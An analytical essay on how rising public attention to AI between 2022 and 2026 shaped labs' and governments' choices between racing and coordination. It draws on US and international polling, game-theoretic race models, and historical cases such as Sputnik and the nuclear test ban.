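# How rising public attention to AI has changed what labs and states do, 2022 to 2026

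## Public attention to AI since 2022

Public attention to artificial intelligence (AI) rose sharply after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a web browser could use for free. Until then, AI had mostly interested specialists, investors and a few government offices. Within four years, AI was a regular subject of opinion polls, election campaigns and meetings between heads of government.

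Over the same period, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, spent heavily to outdo one another but also made joint statements about safety. Governments competed over chips and met at summits to discuss shared risks. Rivals coordinate when they change their conduct on the understanding that the others will do the same. They race when they speed up, spend more or accept more risk because a rival might get ahead. Observers disagree about whether public attention pushed labs and states towards coordination or racing, and it may have done both. Any answer depends on how much attention AI received, from whom, and for what.

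### Salience and opinion

Political scientists use the word salience for the attention an issue gets and the weight people give it when they judge a government or vote. Salience is separate from opinion, so a voter may want strict rules for AI companies but never think of them when voting. This matters because a politician who ignores majority opinion suffers politically only if some of that majority will hold the issue against them.

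Attention among the general public (mass salience) can also change separately from attention among ministers, legislators, executives and investors (elite salience). The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT was released, so at least one major decision came from elite attention alone.

People also pay attention to different aspects of AI. Risk salience is attention to the harm AI could do, and prize salience is attention to the money or power it could bring. A parent worried about a child's chatbot is unlikely to ask for the same policy as a finance minister hoping for growth.

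### What drew attention

- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later.
- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. The pause was to last at least six months, and the letter urged governments to impose one if the labs would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.
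- On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stand until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.
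- In 2026 data centres became an issue in major US election races, and lab leaders called in September for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press. Warnings about rogue AI agents, programs that act on their own, circulated in the same weeks. On 3 November some voters decided local ballot measures on data centres.

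Signing these documents required little of the signatories. The pause letter asked labs for a substantial sacrifice, but no major lab stopped training, and Musk, who had signed it, announced his own lab, xAI, in July 2023. The extinction statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular, which may be why three competing chief executives signed it. None of the three signed the 2025 statement, which demanded a prohibition.

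Campaigners also used polls to argue that the public was behind them. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults whose interviews ended on 5 October 2025, about two weeks before the superintelligence statement. A year later, in the week before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Showing that this opposition could swing votes, as the headline proposed, would require other evidence about how much the issue matters to voters.

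### Measuring the rise

Repeated polls give the longest record. Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in mid-2025. The rise came within nine months of ChatGPT's release, a period that also included both of the 2023 statements.

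Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated several April 2025 questions in March 2026 and found Americans more pessimistic about AI. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

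Most US adults have already heard about AI, so measured awareness has little room to rise. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 78% of US adults in February and March had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In June and July the figure was 76%, and only 5% had heard nothing at all. People learning that AI existed therefore does not explain any change in American politics that year.

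Counts of searches and news stories are better evidence of when surges in attention happened than of how large or significant they were. Google publishes search volumes as an index relative to a peak, and people who search for "ChatGPT" are probably trying to use it rather than showing support for regulation. News counts mostly reflect what editors chose to run.

Legislators and business executives also mentioned AI more often in 2023 than in 2022. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of data on the field, counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. It also counted 394 Fortune 500 earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results to investors, that mentioned AI in 2023, up from 266 the year before. Neither count distinguishes concern about AI's risks from interest in its benefits,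 since a legislator may bring up AI to restrict it or to subsidise it. But executives on earnings calls are addressing shareholders, so most of those mentions were probably about money.

### Concern without priority

This evidence doesn't show how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. When pollsters ask people to choose among issues, the share who pick AI is much smaller.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the US magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, close to the 6% among all voters. The 7%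 is approximate because the survey figures are rounded, but on these figures expecting extinction has almost no bearing on how a voter ranks AI as an issue.

Some respondents may have been expressing unease rather than making a forecast, since agreeing in a survey that something terrible is likely has no consequences for them. Others may have meant it but thought the danger was distant, or that no election could affect it. Jain leaned towards distance as the explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they do not see the effects in their own lives. The Quinnipiac figures from March fit that explanation, because 70% expected fewer jobs for people generally, while only 30% of employed respondents worried about AI making their own job obsolete.

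A poll with a fixed list of answers produced a similar result. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from 16 options. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%. Across both choices, 46% picked cost of living, while AI tied with taxes and drug abuse.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, based on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. It also found that AI had gained more in importance over the year than any other issue, though issues near the bottom have the most room to climb. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported, from Blue Rose's polling, that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI could pass those issues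 and still rank low overall, because few voters prioritize them. In Echelon's poll, abortion and gun rights drew 2% each and the environment 6%.

Question wording explains some of the difference between polls. People who rate issues one at a time can call all of them important, and usually do. Choosing from a list forces them to leave some out, but also reminds them of issues they would not have thought of. An open question gives no such reminder. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), by the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. Allowing five answers captures concerns that a question limited to two would miss. About seven in ten people mentioned at least one economic issue.

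YouGov's long-running *Most important issues facing the US* tracks which issue registered voters call most important. Until June 2025, respondents rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally. Since then, they have picked from the full list, so any change in the results across that date may be partly due to the new format.

Issue labels in polls can also hide concern about AI. A worker who fears being replaced by software may choose "jobs and the economy", and a household that blames a data centre for its electricity bill may choose "cost of living". Blue Rose argues that voters experience AI and living costs as a single threat. If so, the share of people who choose AI from a list of issues understates how much AI matters to votes. The argument is convenient for the firm, which tests political messages by how far they raise support for Democrats, but the coding problem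 is real. Answers about worry can also mislead if read too literally. In Blue Rose's own March survey, 52% were concerned that they or a relative might lose a job in the next year, while 56% were concerned that this might happen because of AI, even though the first possibility includes the second.

An issue that ranks low among the public's priorities can rise quickly. In the open-ended series from AP-NORC, 2% of adults named abortion or women's rights in 2020, before the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion. The figure was 16% at the end of 2024 and 4% a year later. Jain drew the same comparison, noting that polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

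Public opinion changed only modestly after the warnings of September 2026. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, compared with 55% in March. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Several pollsters, including YouGov, asked about the pace of AI development during the year. Pew Research Center published its results in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults.

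| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | 22–25 January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The figures in the "too fast" column barely change between February and September. The polls are not strictly comparable, since almost everyone in the AP-NORC sample gave a view and about one in six in Pew's did not, but they don't appear to show a surge. Measures of how severe people's concern is may have had more room to grow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described rising concern in late September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described rising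 concern in Britain after that month's warnings.

AI did not dominate the 2026 US midterms either. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the vote, cited an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

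*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff by Punchbowl News, found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in November, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. A member of Congress who received that advice had little electoral reason to put AI ahead of prices, however alarming the other polls were.

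### What people attend to

When Americans do think about AI, they think mainly of harms to everyday life. The Annenberg surveys asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. Worry about work is also growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

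Attitudes changed most on data centres. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to new ones in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. The shift was slightly larger among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, so a change in who answered cannot explain it. Views on regulation and on AI's overall effect did not change significantly over the same months. Unlike most of what people fear about AI, a data centre is a physical building that uses local water and electricity. Opposition was still higher when the building was linked to AI. In Echelon's survey, 53% opposed a local data centre for "digital services", while 62% opposed one for artificial intelligence. That was a larger share than opposed a nuclear power plant.

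Extinction is a smaller part of public concern about AI than the headline figures imply. When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

Officials and executives usually cite competition with China as the reason to move quickly on AI, but the American public gives it less weight than caution. In September, President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In an AP-NORC poll that month, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between the two approaches. Eight in ten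 preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Annenberg survey, 30% of respondents were unsure about AI's effect on competition with China, the highest share for any of the 13 areas.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how concerned they are about AI than in whether they are concerned. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but YouGov found in September that 53% of Democrats called its risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, and 39% of adults trusted neither to handle it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cited an early October Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new federal regulations.

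### What people in seven countries want

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether people in different countries would support rules that bind several countries at once, which American polls cannot show. Their study covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in their aim (making people safer from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). The random variation lets the researchers estimate how much each feature adds to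 a proposal's appeal without relying on people to explain their reasons.

Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals with a safety aim 12 percentage points more often than proposals with an innovation aim. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which dilutes the gap; where the aims differed, the result implies that respondents chose safety roughly six times in ten. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of the three preferences, but people who saw AI as more dangerous leaned further towards safety. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs leaned towards safety less than others did, though this is only indirect evidence about elites in the narrower sense, such as ministers and chief executives.

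Respondents in six countries preferred safety to innovation. The estimate for China was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and American respondents had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with research on trade and environmental politics, where people's views follow their country's competitive position.

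The experiment has two limitations that bear on this last result. Respondents came from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education, which may represent some countries better than others. The proposals also didn't say whether the rival would be bound by the same rules or whether anyone could check, and coordination depends on both. An American with no preference between "national" and "international" regulation might feel differently about a verified agreement with China, or about one that China could break undetected.

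The study also measured what people prefer when asked, not how much the issue matters to them. Even so, it gives little reason to expect strong public demand for international rules in the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most. American indifference at least leaves the US government free to negotiate. The Chinese preference for national rules is a weaker basis for a deal, though it is uncertain how far public opinion constrains Beijing on this.

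## Why attention might produce cooperation or racing

Even if the public wants caution, governments and labs may still race because they also have to consider what their rivals will do. Public attention could make them more willing to hold back together or more afraid of falling behind. It could also have little effect on what they do, even if it changes what they say.

### Five hypotheses

Under the risk hypothesis, attention to harm leads to coordination. Leaders who fear a catastrophe, or who answer to voters who fear one, have less reason to want a lead and more reason to want an arrangement that limits everyone. After a surge of alarm, rivals should accept limits that make them give up something they value. If alarm keeps rising and no rivals accept such limits, the hypothesis is wrong.

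According to the prize hypothesis, attention leads to racing because it alerts investors and ministers to the money and power at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that even attention to risk would lead states to race, because governments alert enough to take safety seriously would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake (quoted in the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*). If the prize hypothesis is right, spending and the pace of releases should rise faster after a surge of attention than before. A continuation of the earlier trend would count against the hypothesis.

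Politicians and executives might instead satisfy an anxious public with statements alone. A voter who worries about AI but ranks it well below the cost of living is unlikely to check whether anyone acted on a declaration from two years earlier. The talk hypothesis therefore predicts many statements and little action that requires sacrifice. It would be wrong if labs or governments responded to attention by giving up something substantial.

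Under the focus hypothesis, whether attention leads to cooperation or racing depends on what people are paying attention to. A government should become more cautious when discussion centers on danger and more competitive when it centers on a rival's progress. If the government's conduct stays the same while the focus changes, the hypothesis is wrong. This claim is stricter than the risk and prize hypotheses because it requires conduct to change in both directions.

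The null hypothesis is that public attention made no difference, and that better models, the prospect of profit and rivalry between the United States and China would have led labs and states to the same decisions without it. If so, their decisions should follow those three causes even when attention rises or falls independently of them. A change in their decisions that coincided with a surge in attention, while capabilities, expected profits and geopolitics stayed roughly constant, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

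Different hypotheses may be right about different actors. A legislature might respond to worried voters while the labs it regulates respond to excited investors.

### A two-player example

A small game shows how attention could lead to cooperation or racing. Two rival labs or states each decide once, at the same time, whether to race or restrain their development of AI. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

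Racing may also cause a catastrophe that hurts both players equally. The probability of catastrophe is 0.10 if one player races and 0.12 if both do. L is the loss each player thinks it would suffer in a catastrophe, so a player's expected payoff is its original payoff minus the probability of catastrophe times L. Risk salience raises L, and prize salience raises the payoff of 5 that a lone racer can win.

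| Perceived loss (L) | Lone racer's prize | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −6 | −6.2 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |
| 25 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |

When L is zero, each player does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A player that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain would not hold, because each side would gain by breaking it.

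At L = 25, a player does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Restraining yields 3 against 2.5 if the rival restrains, and racing yields −2 against −2.5 if the rival races. This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on how much the players trust each other. At L = 25, a player should restrain if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. The required probability is about 85% at L = 21 and about 9% at L = 40. Growing fear of catastrophe therefore makes an agreement possible from L = 20 and then steadily reduces the trust it requires. Above L = 50 no trust is needed, because restraint is better even against a rival who races.

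Raising the lone racer's prize from 5 to 6 reverses this at L = 25, because breaking an agreement now yields 3.5, while keeping it yields 3. With a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the perceived loss must rise by ten points to offset each extra point on the prize. Publicity that made AI look both more dangerous and more valuable could therefore leave the players racing as before.

Fear of losing, by contrast, raises how confident each player must be that the other will show restraint. Suppose that restraining alone leaves a player subject to a hostile rival, and is worth −2 instead of 0. At L = 25, mutual restraint is still stable because neither player gains by breaking it, but each must now be about 83% sure of the other instead of 50%. American warnings about a Chinese victory therefore support verifying an agreement more than refusing one.

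Cooperation also requires both players to fear catastrophe. If one perceives a loss of 25 and the other perceives none, the unworried player races whatever the other does, and the worried one does better by racing too. Alarm in only one country might therefore not slow either country.

The probabilities are at least within the range of expert opinion. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts on average put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if current practices continued. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is much milder than the loss of human control that advocates of a slowdown usually have in mind.

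*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, analyses a similar game. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Arriving first is worth A, arriving second is worth B, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. Accelerating alone gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the shared cost of a riskier AGI, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a coordination game. For example, if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does only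 when the advantage of arriving first, A − B, is more than four times the shared cost.

In the RAND game, restraint is never the best choice against a rival who accelerates. Both countries bear the full cost c as soon as either accelerates, so joining in adds no danger. But in the worked example, a second racer adds two percentage points of risk, which is the only reason restraint eventually dominates. Whether restraint dominates therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds, and no one has a good estimate of that.

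Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that the two beliefs used to justify an American race also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first.

### What rivals know about each other

In the games above, a player either races or restrains. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety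 level s, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk that its own win ends in disaster. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

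The danger depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. When μ = 2, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. For two teams with that μ and maximum enmity, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if capabilities are public.

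A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, a leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. When enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, though it is still less safe than total ignorance. Lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know.

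The information in this model is about rivals' capabilities, not public attention to AI. But attention gives labs a reason to publish test scores and product announcements, and rivals read them too. Hostile talk about a foreign competitor could also increase enmity, which the model treats as fixed.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) showed in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the danger of public information depends on whether a small lead decides the race. In the earlier model, the state with the highest performance always wins. Real research involves luck, so they gave a state with performance k₁ a probability of beating a state with performance k₂ equal to exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)). The term m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a lead matters. At m = 0 each state has an even chance, and as m grows without limit, the leader's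 chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the earlier model.

Public information has two effects in the model. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut precautions to get ahead. When m is high, the second effect can outweigh the first. When m is low, cutting precautions adds little to a close rival's chance of winning, so the race is safer with public information than with private information. In the paper's illustration, the switch comes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of victory.

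It is uncertain whether a short lead in AI would be decisive. A lead of a few months might be if powerful models can speed up their own development, but it probably would not be if rivals can copy advances quickly. Publicity about a close rival does the most harm in a race where a short lead is decisive, and people who tell governments that a short lead in AI could become permanent are describing that kind of race.

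Information may help most when a team can respond to what its rival does later, which neither of these models allows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

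In one model of two competing firms, the outcome depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. If the risk is high, they can sustain pacing, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either can last. As a rough guide, joint pacing that starts at the safety threshold pays both firms more than joint racing when the yearly risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. For example, if safety research moves at half of top speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, pacing pays more when the risk is above roughly 10% a year.

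The firms in the model can cooperate without government intervention, even though they care only about their own profits. Cooperation becomes harder if they can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about rivals can therefore be dangerous in a single close contest but necessary for keeping an agreement.

### Self-interest and a moratorium

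Critics of the 2025 superintelligence statement argued that a ban was unrealistic because each state would gain by continuing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) answered in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state could have selfish reasons to stop. In their game, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing brings none. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the loss from a catastrophe on the same scale. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow C to be greater than 1, so a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from a safe victory.

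In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and that a state will pause even if its rival races when C reaches about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts safety is less sure of winning. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier to sustain. If the states are unequal, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard prefers to race, since the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

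The argument depends on generous assumptions about the pause. In the model, a paused race still has a winner, who develops superintelligence safely and collects the full prize. Under a prohibition with no end date, states would give up the prize for longer, perhaps forever, so they would have less self-interested reason to support it. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single rational actor, limit the race to two countries and leave verification to other researchers.

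They also claim that rising fear is already driving state policy. They cite the warnings and polls of 2023, which were followed by an American executive order, the Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. None of those measures limited how quickly anyone could develop AI, so the sequence, though suggestive, fits the talk hypothesis about as well. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban.

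Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion, that a larger potential catastrophe does not slow the race. The worked example shows why if the rival is already racing and a second racer adds no danger. Restraining is then worth 0 − 0.10L and racing is worth 1 − 0.10L. Because the expected loss is the same either way, racing is better by 1 however large L is. Tan infers that even a serious accident would not stop the competitors as long as the winner could still expect to gain nearly everything. He proposes changing the payoffs directly, through liability for unsafe deployment or a requirement to share the winnings.

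The disagreement is partly about when the players choose. Abraham and colleagues modelled countries that can adopt a cautious strategy from the start, whereas Tan assumed a race already under way. Tan's assumption looks closer to the situation in 2026. But rivals who are already racing can still slow down. Once each can see and respond to the other's slowdown, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the risk matters again. The case for restraint then depends on trust and verification, which fear alone does not create.

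### How attention reaches policy

All of these models leave out the politics between a worried public and a government's decision. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied those politics using the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) summed up his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He argued that when voters and the media ignore an issue, politicians gain little by opposing business, so managers and their experts largely get the rules they want. He called this quiet politics.

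Applied to AI, Culpepper's theory predicts that labs will have most influence over technical rules that few voters follow, and least over visible matters such as children's safety or data centres. A law that binds every lab in a country could also help them coordinate, since none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. The theory explains less about rivalry between states, because voters in one country cannot bind the other.

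Businesses can also win political fights that attract public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but helped turn the public against an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. An AI lab could similarly present regulation as help for China. Culpepper expected voters to constrain policy on only a few issues, mostly those the media cover, because the public can't follow many at once. When companies disagree, governments can play them off against one another, as happened with large British banks after the financial crisis.

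Attention may not last long enough to be useful. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first only specialists worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is optimistic about solving it. People come to realise what a solution would require, interest gradually declines, and the issue ends up getting only occasional attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea on the organisation of the American government, and found that activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern.

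The cycle implies that governments have a short period to act before voters lose interest or start to consider the drawbacks of acting. The agencies and laws created in that period may still last after public alarm fades. But AI may not follow the pattern, because each new generation of models can bring new incidents that start the cycle again.

### Sputnik and the test ban

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of public information starting a race between close rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After the launch, he gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. An attempt in December failed, but the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. Within a year of Sputnik's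 launch, Congress had also created NASA and increased funding for science education.

Both the American and Soviet governments had announced plans for satellites in 1955, but the American programme became more urgent and better funded after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Much of the fear was about missiles, because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned that they had been wrong, the United States had about 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In a coordination game, a mistaken belief that the rival is racing is enough to start a race.

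Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that many Americans already believe the United States is racing China to superintelligence, although China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, American attention to the supposed race could help to create one.

Nuclear testing is the precedent for coordination. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and a member of its crew died that September. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth, and campaigns against testing spread. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three countries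 signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Public fear of fallout probably helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it was not the only cause. The treaty came nine years after the Bikini accident and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given the American and Soviet leaders a strong reason to reduce tensions. It still allowed underground tests, which both countries used to continue developing weapons, so it dealt with the fallout that had frightened the public much more than with the arms race.

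The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections for them, whereas each could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. A limit on the speed of AI development would resemble the underground ban they failed to reach, since outsiders cannot easily see what a lab is training. Sputnik and the test ban fit the focus hypothesis well, but two famous cases cannot show how often attention leads to cooperation or to racing.

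### Four tests

The same four questions apply to each of the AI cases, from export controls to talks between the United States and China.

- Did the change follow the attention? A decision made before a surge cannot be a response to it. A decision made years later needs some evidence of a connection, such as officials or executives acting on public pressure or responding to a particular event. The relevant attention may be that of ministers or investors, not the public's.
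- Was it costly? An action counts as costly if a lab or government gave up money, time, freedom of action or competitive position. A pledge to continue existing practice costs nothing, however many rivals sign it. Racing can be costly too, so this test separates action from talk but not coordination from racing.
- Did rivals move together? Two labs that publish similar policies in the same month may simply be responding to the same event. The best evidence of coordination is an explicit condition, a shared rule or a way of checking compliance.
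- Would it have happened anyway? No one can rerun the years since 2022 without ChatGPT, but earlier plans and spending trends give some idea of what labs and governments would have done. Comparing actors who had similar capabilities and incentives but received different amounts of attention can also help. If their conduct was the same, attention probably mattered little.

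## Export controls on advanced chips

The United States first imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Public attention came too late to cause these controls, but it could have influenced later changes to the rules. American officials have tightened and loosened them many times since, while public concern about AI grew.

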